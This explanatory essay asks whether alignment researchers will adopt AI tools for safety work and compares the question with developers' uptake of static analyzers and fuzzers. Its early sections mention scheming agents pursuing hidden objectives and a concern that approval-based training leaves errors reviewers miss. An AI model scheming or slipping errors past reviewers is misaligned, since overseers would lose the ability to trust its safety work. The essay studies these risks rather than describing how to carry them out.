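# Will Alignment Researchers Adopt AI to Automate Safety Work?

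## What is being automated, and what adoption means

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems plan to have AI do a growing share of this research, because they doubt that human researchers alone can keep up with the systems they study. The plan requires both capable AI and people who use it. If safety researchers don't use the new tools, their work will continue at human speed while AI speeds up the work around them. If they accept whatever the tools produce, a company may release a dangerous system because it wrongly believes the system has been shown to be safe.

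Whether alignment researchers will adopt AI is partly separate from whether the AI is good enough. Adoption means regularly using a tool in real work, including acting on its output, so having a license or doing a trial run does not count.

### Three kinds of work

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Speeding up training code is a common example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Researchers sometimes call this a number-go-up task,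 meaning that success is a score anyone can compute.

In an everyday alignment task, a researcher who suspects that a chatbot flatters its users might write some test conversations, retrain a copy of the model on different examples and compare the two models. The comparison yields a number, but someone still has to judge whether the test conversations resemble the flattery that matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls tasks without clear success criteria "fuzzy" and argues that alignment has more of them than capability research does. Capability researchers can usually measure the property they want, but alignment researchers cannot put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They rely instead on stand-ins such as honesty tests and experiments on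 weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can conclude from the results.

Automation may therefore reach different parts of the field at different times. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes running experiments, conceptual work (deciding what to aim for and how to measure it), and engineering a particular system to be more aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. He counts designing the measurements, often the hardest part of an experimental project, as conceptual work, where it is harder to tell what counts as progress.

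Oversight means checking what AI systems do and produce, and it can be done by people or other AI systems. A routine example is reviewing a change to a program before it goes live. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer now reads proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Overseers, alignment researchers, security teams and software maintainers are all defenders, in the sense that they try to find and fix dangers before they cause harm.

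### Where the plan came from

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, is an early statement of the plan to automate alignment research. They thought a solution that would keep working as AI grew more capable would probably be very hard to find. They proposed the smaller goal of building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and letting it take over more and more of the work. Human researchers would spend less time producing research and more time reviewing what AI systems produced. The plan depends on their stated belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". They conceded that even the least capable model that could help might be too dangerous to use.

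OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", whose work the company could then scale up with more computing power. The team planned to use AI systems to help grade work that people cannot grade alone, and to automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike said that once the team had built the automated researcher, they would ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

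A footnote to the 2023 announcement already made adoption part of the goal by specifying that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it is solved.

The term automated alignment researcher, or AAR, now stands for an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyzes alignment experiments with little human direction. An agent is an AI system that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor. AI companies still hold versions of the plan to automate alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported in September 2026 that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and adds that such a system could also be an alignment researcher. Anthropic wrote in August 2026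 that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, so that safety research can keep pace. Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they want to automate research because they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

Google DeepMind has been more reserved. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that AI may have to take on more safety tasks if progress accelerates, but that building an AI system to do safety research is not the main goal of their approach. They do rely on AI for oversight, because they expect that people alone won't be able to supervise sufficiently powerful systems.

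Bowkis and colleagues call automation "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence and sketch how it might work. Researchers build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Each generation of agents then helps gather evidence on whether the next is safe, and people hand over more of the work in each round. The authors worry about mistakes that nobody notices. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors reviewers can see and leave the ones they are least likely to catch. An overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

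People inside the companies have doubts as well. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki thinks the best argument for moving quickly toward much smarter models is that defenses against dangerous AI will have to be built with them. He also warns that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn finds the argument for moving quickly circular, and OpenAI says it cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

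### From access to action

A tool can fail to help at any of four steps. One example is a program that reads a model's conversations and flags the ones that look deceptive. First, the researchers need access to it, so their employer has to pay for it and allow it to read the data. Second, someone has to try it, perhaps on last month's conversations. Third, the researchers have to use it regularly, which here would mean running it on every new model. Fourth, they have to act on the output, for example by investigating a flagged conversation and delaying a release because of what they find. Dismissing a warning also counts as acting on the output if the researcher has checked it and found it mistaken, but not if they closed it unread.

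Most of the available figures concern regular use. OpenAI ranked the members of its research organization by how much they used coding agents, and at the start of 2026 the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used them daily and consumed more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, while the figure at the 90th percentile was over $7,000. Regular use thus seems to have reached at least half of the organization, though its intensity still varied more than tenfold. Kahn takes the gap to mean that a few people are comfortable directing many agents and that most use them "more sparingly and hesitantly", but $600 a day is not hesitant use by ordinary standards.

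Spending figures show only how much the agents ran, so it is harder to tell from them how far people act on what the agents produce. OpenAI provides some indirect evidence. It reports that people still judge which results to pursue, and that someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so staff were evidently following the work. But the figures cover everyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and do not show what alignment researchers in particular did.

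An employer can also make regular use compulsory. At Anthropic, for example, an AI reviewer reads code changes automatically, so engineers don't choose whether to use it. The people involved still decide whether to take its comments seriously.

### Why people use tools, and how they come to rely on them

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis introduced in 1989, is the usual starting point for explaining why people take up one tool and ignore another. It explains use by two beliefs, and *Technology Acceptance Model* quotes his definitions of both. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes that a system would improve their job performance. Perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe that using it would take no effort.

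Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, developed questionnaires to measure how useful and how easy to use people think a program is. He tested them in two studies with 152 users and four programs, and compared the answers with how much people said they used the programs. Usefulness correlated with current use at 0.63 and ease of use at 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with people's predictions of their own future use were 0.85 and 0.59. His analysis suggested that ease of use may matter mainly because an easy tool seems more useful. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) found a similar pattern over time. After 14 weeks, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use a system, while the small effect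 of ease of use had faded.

In this model, usefulness means how much users think a tool helps them do their own jobs. A researcher whose employer rewards finished experiments may therefore see little personal benefit in a safety tool that prevents an accident two years later, however valuable it is to everyone else. The model also covers only use, so it doesn't measure whether someone who opens a tool every day trusts it far too much.

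Research on automation has dealt with that problem more directly. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished disuse, neglecting or underusing automation, from misuse, relying on it too much. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. In AI safety, "misuse" usually means deliberately using AI to cause harm, so "over-reliance" is the clearer word for accepting a tool's output with less checking than its reliability warrants.

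More information can increase over-reliance on AI. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind on people who check facts in AI output. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but when they also saw details such as the AI's reasoning and stated confidence, they could come to trust it too much, and their overall accuracy fell.

### What a warning costs

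Parasuraman and Riley blame disuse largely on false alarms, which even a fairly accurate tool can produce in large numbers. Suppose a program consists of 10,000 functions, the small units from which programmers build software, and 100 of them contain a security flaw. A tool flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound functions, which adds 495 false positives, or warnings about problems that aren't real. The tool's precision, the share of its warnings that are about real problems, is therefore 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

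Somebody has to triage the list, which means sorting the warnings by whether they are real and how much they matter. The checking time is how long people need to decide whether they can rely on the output. At ten minutes per warning, it comes to 97.5 hours, or 65 minutes for every real flaw.

Precision falls as flaws get rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 functions were flawed, the same tool would find 9 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so its precision would be below 2%. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often overlook this effect when they balance false alarms against missed cases. A stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but usually misses more real faults.

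Checking research can take much longer than ten minutes, since a reviewer may have to rerun an experiment or question its whole design. In its 2022 argument, OpenAI assumed that checking research would remain much less work than doing it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), on AI agents that run alignment experiments on their own, raises the possibility that evaluating experiments will replace coming up with ideas as the main bottleneck. Bowkis and colleagues go further, arguing that human judgment is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, so extra hours of review may not help much. An overworked reviewer can save time by ignoring the output or accepting it unchecked, so time-consuming checks can lead to disuse in one team and over-reliance in another.

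Software security is a natural place to look for evidence about adoption because its tools, like those for alignment, search for rare, hidden faults, and their benefit is the harm they prevent. The comparison may fail, however, because engineers can often prove that a security flaw is real by making the program misbehave, and alignment researchers often have no such test.

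## Static analyzers: why developers ignored warnings they thought useful

A static analyzer looks for likely bugs by examining source code without running it. Its warnings usually don't show the code failing, so a person has to read the code and decide whether the bug is real. In this respect, static analyzers are more like alignment tools than most security tools are. Static analyzers have existed for decades, many are free, and programmers generally think well of them, yet many programmers have not used them.

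*Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a flaw in the X server, a widely used program for displaying windows on a screen. The flaw could give an ordinary user full control of some machines. The X server's developers announced it in 2014, after a free analyzer called cppcheck flagged it. The flaw dated from 1991, and several older tools could have found it.

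### How an analyzer finds a bug, and why it makes mistakes

FindBugs is a free analyzer for programs written in Java. Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues (2008), in *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs*, illustrate what it does with mistakes from the Java software that Sun Microsystems distributed. Here is one:

```
if (g != null)
    paintScrollBars(g, colors);
g.dispose();
```

`g` should refer to an object, and `null` means that there is no object. The first two lines draw scroll bars only if `g` is not `null`. The last line uses `g` in either case, so the program crashes when `g` is `null`. An analyzer detects the bug by following both outcomes of the test and finding that one leads to a line that uses `g` when it is `null`.

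Other cases are harder. Suppose a program creates an empty variable, fills it if condition A holds, and later uses it if condition B holds. It crashes only when B holds and A does not. If B never holds without A, the code is fine, but the analyzer may have to check much of the rest of the program to establish that. No analyzer can always do so, because whether a program reaches a given line can depend on whether an earlier calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine that for every program.

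An analyzer therefore has to either warn about cases it can't decide, which raises some false alarms, or skip them, which misses some bugs. FindBugs skips them, so for missing objects like `g`, it reports only code that is certain to crash if it runs.

That policy made its warnings very accurate, at least in a narrow sense. Ayewah and his coauthors reviewed 379 of the more important warnings about one official release of Java and attributed only 5 to faulty analysis. Another 160, over 40%, were correct but hardly worth a programmer's time, because they concerned code that could never run or bugs with little or no effect. Only 38 seemed to point to bugs with a substantial effect. The researchers were judging their own tool, and they concede that other reviewers would have sorted the warnings a little differently.

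### Twenty interviews

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen worked at a large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The interviewers asked about their experience with analyzers, watched nearly all the developers use one, and had them sketch or describe a tool they would like better.

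All 20 developers thought static analysis was beneficial. Five said it saved them from tedious manual searching, and seven said it helped their team, for instance by catching silly mistakes early. The researchers then sorted the remarks by topic and counted how many developers said something good about each topic and how many said something bad, with some developers counted in both groups.

| Topic | Developers with praise | Developers with complaints |
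|---|---|---|
| The tool's output, including false positives | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |
| Adjusting the tool | 3 | 17 |
| Understanding the warnings | 10 | 19 |
| Fit with the way they work | 7 | 15 |

A static analyzer can produce thousands of warnings on a large project. One developer, Jason, remembered a long FindBugs list as "a bunch of junk to sift through", which put him off using the tool at all. Some participants thought they could tolerate false positives and long lists if the tool presented them better.

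The most common complaint was that warnings did not explain what the problem was, why it was a problem and what to do instead. A developer who doesn't understand a warning can't tell whether it is a false positive, so poor explanations make even correct warnings more work to check. The difficulty that came up most often was the lack of a good "quick fix", a correction the tool offers to make. Not everyone trusted these fixes. One developer had needed to repair automated changes by hand, and another worried that a fix might change what his code did.

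Many of them also disliked leaving their development environment to run the analyzer or read its results. Others complained that it was slow. "If it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it," Jason said. Teams had no easy way to share settings, and one developer wanted to record judgments more subtle than "ignore", such as that a warning was harmless now but might matter after a later change.

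Interviewing 20 developers is a good way to uncover reasons but a poor way to measure how common they are. If a barrier affects one developer in five, a random sample of 20 will include at least one affected person about 99% of the time. But if 14 people in such a sample complained about something, the share of all developers with that complaint could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. This sample also wasn't random. As Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, they recruited through their industry contacts and interviewed only people who had used analyzers, which excluded anyone who had never heard of the tools.

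### What larger surveys found

*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) surveyed 375 Microsoft developers, out of 2,000 invited at random. Respondents ranked their worst difficulties with analyzers from a list of 15. The wrong checks being on by default came first, unclear warning messages second, and false positives third. Missed bugs came second to last. Developers complained, for example, about rules for naming variables and warnings about spelling mistakes in comments. Such a warning can be correct and still feel like a false alarm to someone who doesn't care about the rule.

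Only 9% of respondents, or about 34 people, said they had used an analyzer and then stopped. Roughly a quarter of them stopped because their team no longer required it, and 18% because they had moved to a team or company that didn't use one. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers often stop for reasons other than frustration with the tool. Developers can also keep running a tool without acting on its warnings, which doesn't count as adoption. One respondent wrote that "so many people ignore" their team's analyzer because of false positives.

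*Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025) reviewed six studies of developers published between 2013 and 2024 and found that false positives and poor messages remained leading causes of dissatisfaction with analyzers. One of the six, *Why Do Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools?* (Wright and Ali, 2020), asked the opposite of Johnson's question. According to the review, almost 80% of its respondents said that analyzers helped them write better code, and about 30% used one because of company policy, but respondents looked closely at only 65% of the reports.

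People who work on security may be more willing than other developers to accept false alarms in order to catch more flaws. The newest survey in the review, from 2024, asked 1,003 developers about analyzers that look for security flaws, and only 204 had used one. Most of those users left the settings alone, but those who changed them turned checks on more often than off. This evidence is indirect and comes from a minority of users, but it fits Facebook's earlier experience with its own security engineers.

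### True warnings that customers rejected

Coverity turned an academic analyzer into a commercial product in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. To win a sale, its engineers ran the tool on a company's code and showed the results to the programmers within hours. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block et al., 2010) describes what happened at these meetings.

In one case the tool correctly reported that the instructions inside a loop beginning `for (i = 1; i < 0; i++)` were dead code. They never run, because the count starts at 1 and the loop repeats only while the count is below 0. The programmer disagreed, because "a loop executes at least once". Another programmer insisted that the language allowed him to write one place past the end of an array, which is a classic way to corrupt memory. After a heated argument he proposed that they agree to disagree.

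Few programmers were that badly mistaken, but programmers commonly labeled a warning false when they didn't understand it. Coverity responded by giving up some of its analyses. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another. It could find these errors without too much difficulty, but they were too hard to explain to many users. The company left real bugs unreported so that people would keep reading the other warnings.

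In Coverity's experience, false warnings easily caused problems once they exceeded 30% of the total. People began to ignore the tool and missed the real bugs among the false ones. As their trust fell, they dismissed more of the complicated true warnings, which lowered their trust further. The first few warnings mattered most. The company aimed for a false positive rate below 20% in its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

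A vendor has an interest in blaming its customers' confusion, but Google saw something similar among its own engineers. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), developers complained about once a week that a certain check had miscounted the values they passed to a text-formatting function. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developers were using others. The team rewrote the warning to include this, and the complaints stopped.

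### From a nightly list to code review

Facebook came close to a controlled test of the timing of warnings. Its analyzer, Infer, looks for crashes and other faults in the company's mobile apps and server code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the team first ran Infer every night on the Android app's code, went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of these problems, even though the team had worked to get false positives below what it believed was 20%.

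The team then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues comment on a change before it joins the company's code. Infer examined each proposed change and posted its warnings alongside the human reviewers' comments. Developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported, although the analysis and its false positive rate were the same as before. Facebook put the figure at around 80% when it released Infer to the public in 2015. By 2019 developers had fixed more than 100,000 problems reported by Infer before the code went into use.

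Facebook's developers were less surprised than the Infer team and gave two explanations. A warning from a nightly list interrupts a developer's work, and they have to recall how other code works before they can judge it, whereas during review they are already thinking about the relevant code. A warning shown during review is also more likely to reach the right person, because it goes to whoever just wrote the change, while the author of an old bug may have left the company.

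The move to code review also changed which problems developers saw. The nightly run covered all the code, including parts that had been in use without obvious trouble, while the version in code review normally reported only problems that the change itself introduced. In Google's surveys, developers considered 74% of the problems real when they met them while compiling new code, against 21% when the problems were in code already checked in, where testing and human review have usually caught the worst bugs. So some of Infer's improvement probably came from showing people warnings that mattered more to them. Still, going from nearly 0% to 70% is a very large change for a tool whose analysis had not improved.

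A warning that arrives after review is also easier to miss among other work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, where an important alert can get lost among trivial ones.

### Google's limit on unwelcome warnings

Putting warnings into code review was not enough by itself. Google had tried it with FindBugs years before Infer, and the attempt failed.

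In 2006 Google began running a static analyzer every night and posting the results on a web page, which few developers visited. Two engineers then spent half their time picking out the important warnings and filed more than 1,000 bug reports in six months. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers set aside a week to work through FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Lack of time to check the warnings can't fully explain why so few were fixed, since the engineers had set aside the week to do so. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

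Meanwhile Google had started showing FindBugs warnings as comments in code review. Ayewah and colleagues reported in 2008 that more than 200 people had confirmed or dismissed thousands of warnings in six months, and concluded that developers would fix problems if the warnings appeared smoothly in their normal work. But Google dropped the feature in 2011, when it replaced its review software. Developers had lost confidence in the tool because too many warnings were not worth acting on. Each developer could also filter the comments, so two people working on the same code might see different warnings. By 2014 only 35 developers at Google were running FindBugs themselves, 20 of them just once.

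The replacement was Tricorder, a system that runs many analyzers on each proposed change and posts their warnings in code review. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (*Tricorder*, 2015) built it around what they call an effective false positive, any warning the developer chooses not to act on. This includes correct warnings that nobody understands, but not mistaken ones if the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it improves the code. Google gives the example of a check that flags a possibly wrong command for searching a table. Even if the programmer chose that command deliberately, a more explicit one makes the code easier to read.

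Google allows checks in code review up to 10% effective false positives. To enforce the limit, Tricorder puts a "Not useful" button on every warning. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author of the change to deal with the problem, and the author can often apply a suggested fix with a click. Google then calculates a rate for each analyzer:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

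An analyzer goes on probation when its "Not useful" rate reaches 10%, and whoever wrote it has to improve it. Google may switch it off immediately if the rate exceeds 25%. The rate for the whole system was around 5% in 2014. By January 2018, Tricorder was analyzing about 50,000 changes a day, and reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

These figures are less impressive than Infer's fix rate. Google's definition of an effective false positive includes warnings that developers silently ignore, but its formula counts only warnings that drew a click. In 2015 Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings on an average day, and fewer than 800 drew a "Please fix" or a "Not useful". Most of the others were never displayed because they concerned lines the developer had not changed, and many developers fix problems without clicking. Still, Sadowski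 and colleagues could not measure how many warnings people saw. A low false-positive rate means that Tricorder seldom annoyed developers enough to make them complain, but not that they acted on 95% of the warnings.

Better evidence comes from Google's code. After Tricorder began flagging one needless programming habit, instances of it across the code fell sharply, as developers stopped adding new ones and cleaned up old ones.

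### Colleagues and employers

Most of the changes at Google and Facebook concerned the tools, while Witschey and his coauthors studied the people around the user. They asked developers at 14 companies how often they used security tools, including static analyzers, and how much they agreed with statements about their work. Most respondents didn't use the tools, so the researchers ran a second survey on mailing lists for people who did, offering early participants a $15 gift card. They discarded 313 of the 374 responses because each had taken less than five minutes, and many of these seemed to come from automated programs.

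The researchers estimated how much the odds of using security tools rose with each extra point of agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. The increase was largest for "I have seen what others do using security tools", where each point went with odds 4.46 times as high. Next came having superiors who expected developers to use the tools, at 4.37 times. The odds were 3.62 times as high for believing that the tools made one's job easier, but only 1.49 times as high for "I work on software for which security is very important". For a developer with a 50% chance of using security tools, one more point of agreement about having seen others use them would go with an 82% chance, and one more point about the importance of security with a 60% chance.

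The survey can't establish causation. People who use security tools have more opportunities to see others use them, so part of the 4.46 may result from adoption. The survey also counted developers as users if a tool checked their code automatically, so the link with company policy is partly true by definition. When the researchers put all the statements into one model, having seen others use the tools remained the strongest predictor, but the expectations of superiors were no longer a predictor.

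Other evidence does point to employers having a real effect. In earlier interviews by members of the same team, every developer whose employer required security tools used them. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led the research, told Dark Reading for *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* (2015) that he had expected managers to matter little because developers are fairly independent. The reasons Microsoft's developers gave for stopping are also consistent with employers having an effect.

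Witschey and colleagues suggest why concern about security might have so little effect. When a security tool works, it prevents something bad from happening, and nobody notices. But a developer who watches a colleague find a bug with one sees evidence that the tool is worth the trouble.

Google typically doesn't require its engineers to use static analysis, but code review puts some pressure on them to do so. The reviewer sees the same warnings as the engineer who wrote the change and usually withholds approval until that engineer has dealt with the comments.

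### Who has to act

Lists of warnings can work well if reading them is somebody's job. Facebook has a second analyzer, Zoncolan, which looks for security and privacy flaws in more than 100 million lines of code. Some of its warnings go to an on-call security engineer, who can comment on a change during review. Security engineers can also search and sort all the warnings across the codebase, much like the lists that app developers had ignored. Facebook accepts more false alarms from Zoncolan than from Infer because a missed flaw could expose people's private data. Even so, people acted on more than 80% of its reports in 2019, and it detected 43% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers did.

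Coverity's customers often had its tool run by someone with no reason to care about the results. The engineer who ran it each night might be judged only on whether every program finished without an error. Managers wanted the number of bugs to fall. At one company, the tool had found about 2,400 errors, and programmers had fixed half of them. Then an upgrade raised the count to 3,600, and the manager was furious. Other customers avoided such surprises by never upgrading. Some programmers weren't worried by a bug that would crash their product, because the only consequence for them would be a call from the customer.

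Google moved much of the work from the developers who receive warnings to the people who write the checks. When a developer clicks "Not useful" on a warning, this opens a bug report for the team that owns the analyzer. Before Google makes a new check stop code from compiling, the tool's developers fix the existing violations across the company's code and send each team the changes to approve. In a survey of people who had received these fixes, 57% were happy to get them and 2% objected.

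Developers could therefore ignore static analysis at one company and routinely use much the same kind at another, or do each at different times at the same company. Their response depended on how many warnings deserved attention, when they arrived, and whether the person who received them had a reason to act. An alignment team could copy most of what Google and Facebook did about timing and responsibility, and companies that put AI reviewers into code review already copy some of it. Google's 10% limit would be harder to adopt. Google can correct most of its software quickly and easily after release, so it can switch off a check that annoys people and let some bugs through. A team looking for rare signs of deception in a powerful model may have to keep a check running even when most of its warnings are false.

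## Fuzzers: effective tools that are hard to set up

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Because it runs the code, it can include in a bug report the input that caused the failure. A programmer who doubts the report can run the program on that input and watch it fail, which settles the kind of argument Coverity's engineers had with their customers. Fuzzers have found tens of thousands of bugs, but many organizations don't use them. Plöger (2024), in *On the Usability of Coverage-Based Fuzzing of C/C++ Programs*, notes that fuzzing is more than 30 years old and that many companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, still don't use it.

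### From a valid file to a crash

Suppose a programmer wants to test a library (code that other programs use) that opens image files. She gives the fuzzer a few valid images, called the seed corpus. The fuzzer copies one, makes a small random change and runs the library on the result, while recording which parts of the code run. If the altered image runs code that no earlier input did, the fuzzer keeps it to alter again. Otherwise it discards the image. Fuzzers often repeat this hundreds or thousands of times a second. When the library crashes, the fuzzer saves the image responsible, and the programmer can use it to reproduce the crash, find the faulty line and check that her fix works. Some memory errors don't crash a program, so programmers usually add checks when building it that stop the program when such an error occurs.

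The record of which code ran, called coverage, makes the search far faster than random guessing. Say the library rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the library checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte lets it run more code. A fuzzer that keeps the files that reach new code, and randomizes one of the four bytes on each try, needs about 1,024 tries per byte, or about 4,100 in all.

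A fuzzer can run a line of code many times and still miss a bug in it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without a failure. The function divides by zero only if one value in the input is exactly 4,312.

A fuzzer produces only strings of bytes, so somebody has to write a harness, a small program that passes them to the code under test. For the image library it might look like this:

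```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Image *img = decode_image(data, size);
    if (img != NULL)
        free_image(img);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with new `data`. The harness calls the library to decode the data as an image, then releases the memory. Most real harnesses are harder to write, because a library may need setup, require calls in a certain order, or take complicated data structures that the harness has to build from raw bytes. A harness that gets any of this wrong can cause crashes that don't come from bugs in the library. A harness that leaves out half of the library's functions will never find the bugs in those functions.

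According to *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, a key benefit of fuzzing is that it typically produces a failing test, not just a warning. Programmers only get this benefit once the fuzzer is running.

### Where people got stuck

Plöger, Meier and Smith (2021), in *A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer*, compared libFuzzer, a popular fuzzer, with a static analyzer. They recruited 32 master's students in computer science and six people who compete in hacking contests. Most participants ran the analyzer without significant problems but had severe trouble getting libFuzzer to run at all.

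In Plöger, Meier and Smith (2023), *A Usability Evaluation of AFL and libFuzzer with CS Students*, the team gave 47 students more time, up to 20 hours each, with libFuzzer or its main rival, AFL. AFL did better overall, but only 17 students (36%) finished all the tasks, and even they found some of the necessary steps complex and confusing. Few working developers would spend 20 hours on a tool that nobody had asked them to use. Students may be a poor guide to professionals, so Plöger repeated the study with freelance developers and reports that the results strengthened the findings about both fuzzers.

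Experience with fuzzing doesn't always help much either. *Human Side of Smart Contract Fuzzing* (2025) describes a study of six people testing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. Three developed such contracts and three had experience with fuzzing. After 90 to 120 minutes, only two had got past the first bug, which was trivial. The developers were better at writing down the rules a contract should always obey, because they understood the finance, but they had more practical trouble running the fuzzer. Good fuzzing needs both kinds of knowledge, and a team may have them in different people or not at all.

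In *The Human Side of Fuzzing*, Nourry, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) read 829 randomly chosen discussions from GitHub, where many programmers share code and report problems. They found 171 that described a difficulty with fuzzing itself. The most common difficulty, at 18%, was setting up, building or using the fuzzer, followed by clashes between the fuzzer's environment and the project's. They also surveyed 106 people who use fuzzers. About 60% had seen fuzzing break their project's build, the process that turns source code into a working program. "Fuzzing involves getting build systems to work," one wrote. "Build systems are the devil." More than half always or often had trouble generating suitable inputs or reaching the part of the software they wanted to test.

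These figures probably understate the setup problem. Only 7% of the people invited to the survey completed it, and both the survey and the GitHub discussions covered people already involved in fuzzing. People who gave up on a broken build without telling anyone would be missing from both.

Some developers also doubted fuzzers' results, though more narrowly than with static analyzers, because some crashes happen on one run and not on the next. Reproducing failures was the third most common difficulty on GitHub, at 11%, and one respondent called it the hardest part of fuzzing. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that bugs reported by Google's fuzzing service were more often impossible to reproduce in programs written in Go and rarely so in those written in Rust. But most people in these studies were struggling at an earlier stage, before they had found any crashes. A fuzzer's results can't persuade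 developers who never get it running, and developers get little credit for the days they spend on setup.

### What Google took over

In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source software. Google supplies the machines, builds the current version of each project every day, runs several fuzzers on it and reports the crashes to the project's maintainers. It also keeps the useful inputs from earlier runs, so a fuzzer doesn't have to start from nothing each time.

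Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reports that because the service ran all the time, it often caught a bug within hours of its introduction, when the author would still remember the change. Facebook had a similar experience with code review.

*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2025) reports that by May 2025 OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects. By December 2025 it covered more than 1,300 projects, according to GitHub. Many of these projects might never have bought machines for fuzzing or remembered to run a fuzzer every night, but they accepted the service once Google provided the machines and ran the fuzzers for them.

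A project still has to provide harnesses and instructions for building its code. Google pays rewards to encourage this, for example when the harnesses cover more than half of the code. Even so, Görz and colleagues found surprisingly little data from projects with coverage above 50%.

### Harnesses that nobody looks after

When software changes after someone has written a harness for it, the harness may stop testing the parts that matter. Görz and colleagues measured how often this happens in 342 OSS-Fuzz projects, using data from 2016 to 2024. On average, coverage fell only slightly when nobody updated a harness, and the rate of finding bugs held fairly steady. But about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update.

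However, the averages leave out harnesses that had stopped working. About 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because the project no longer built. Updating harnesses also seems to help, because projects that updated them more often also found more bugs per line of code changed. Busy projects with keen maintainers might update more and find more bugs anyway, but bug finding also rose in the week after an update.

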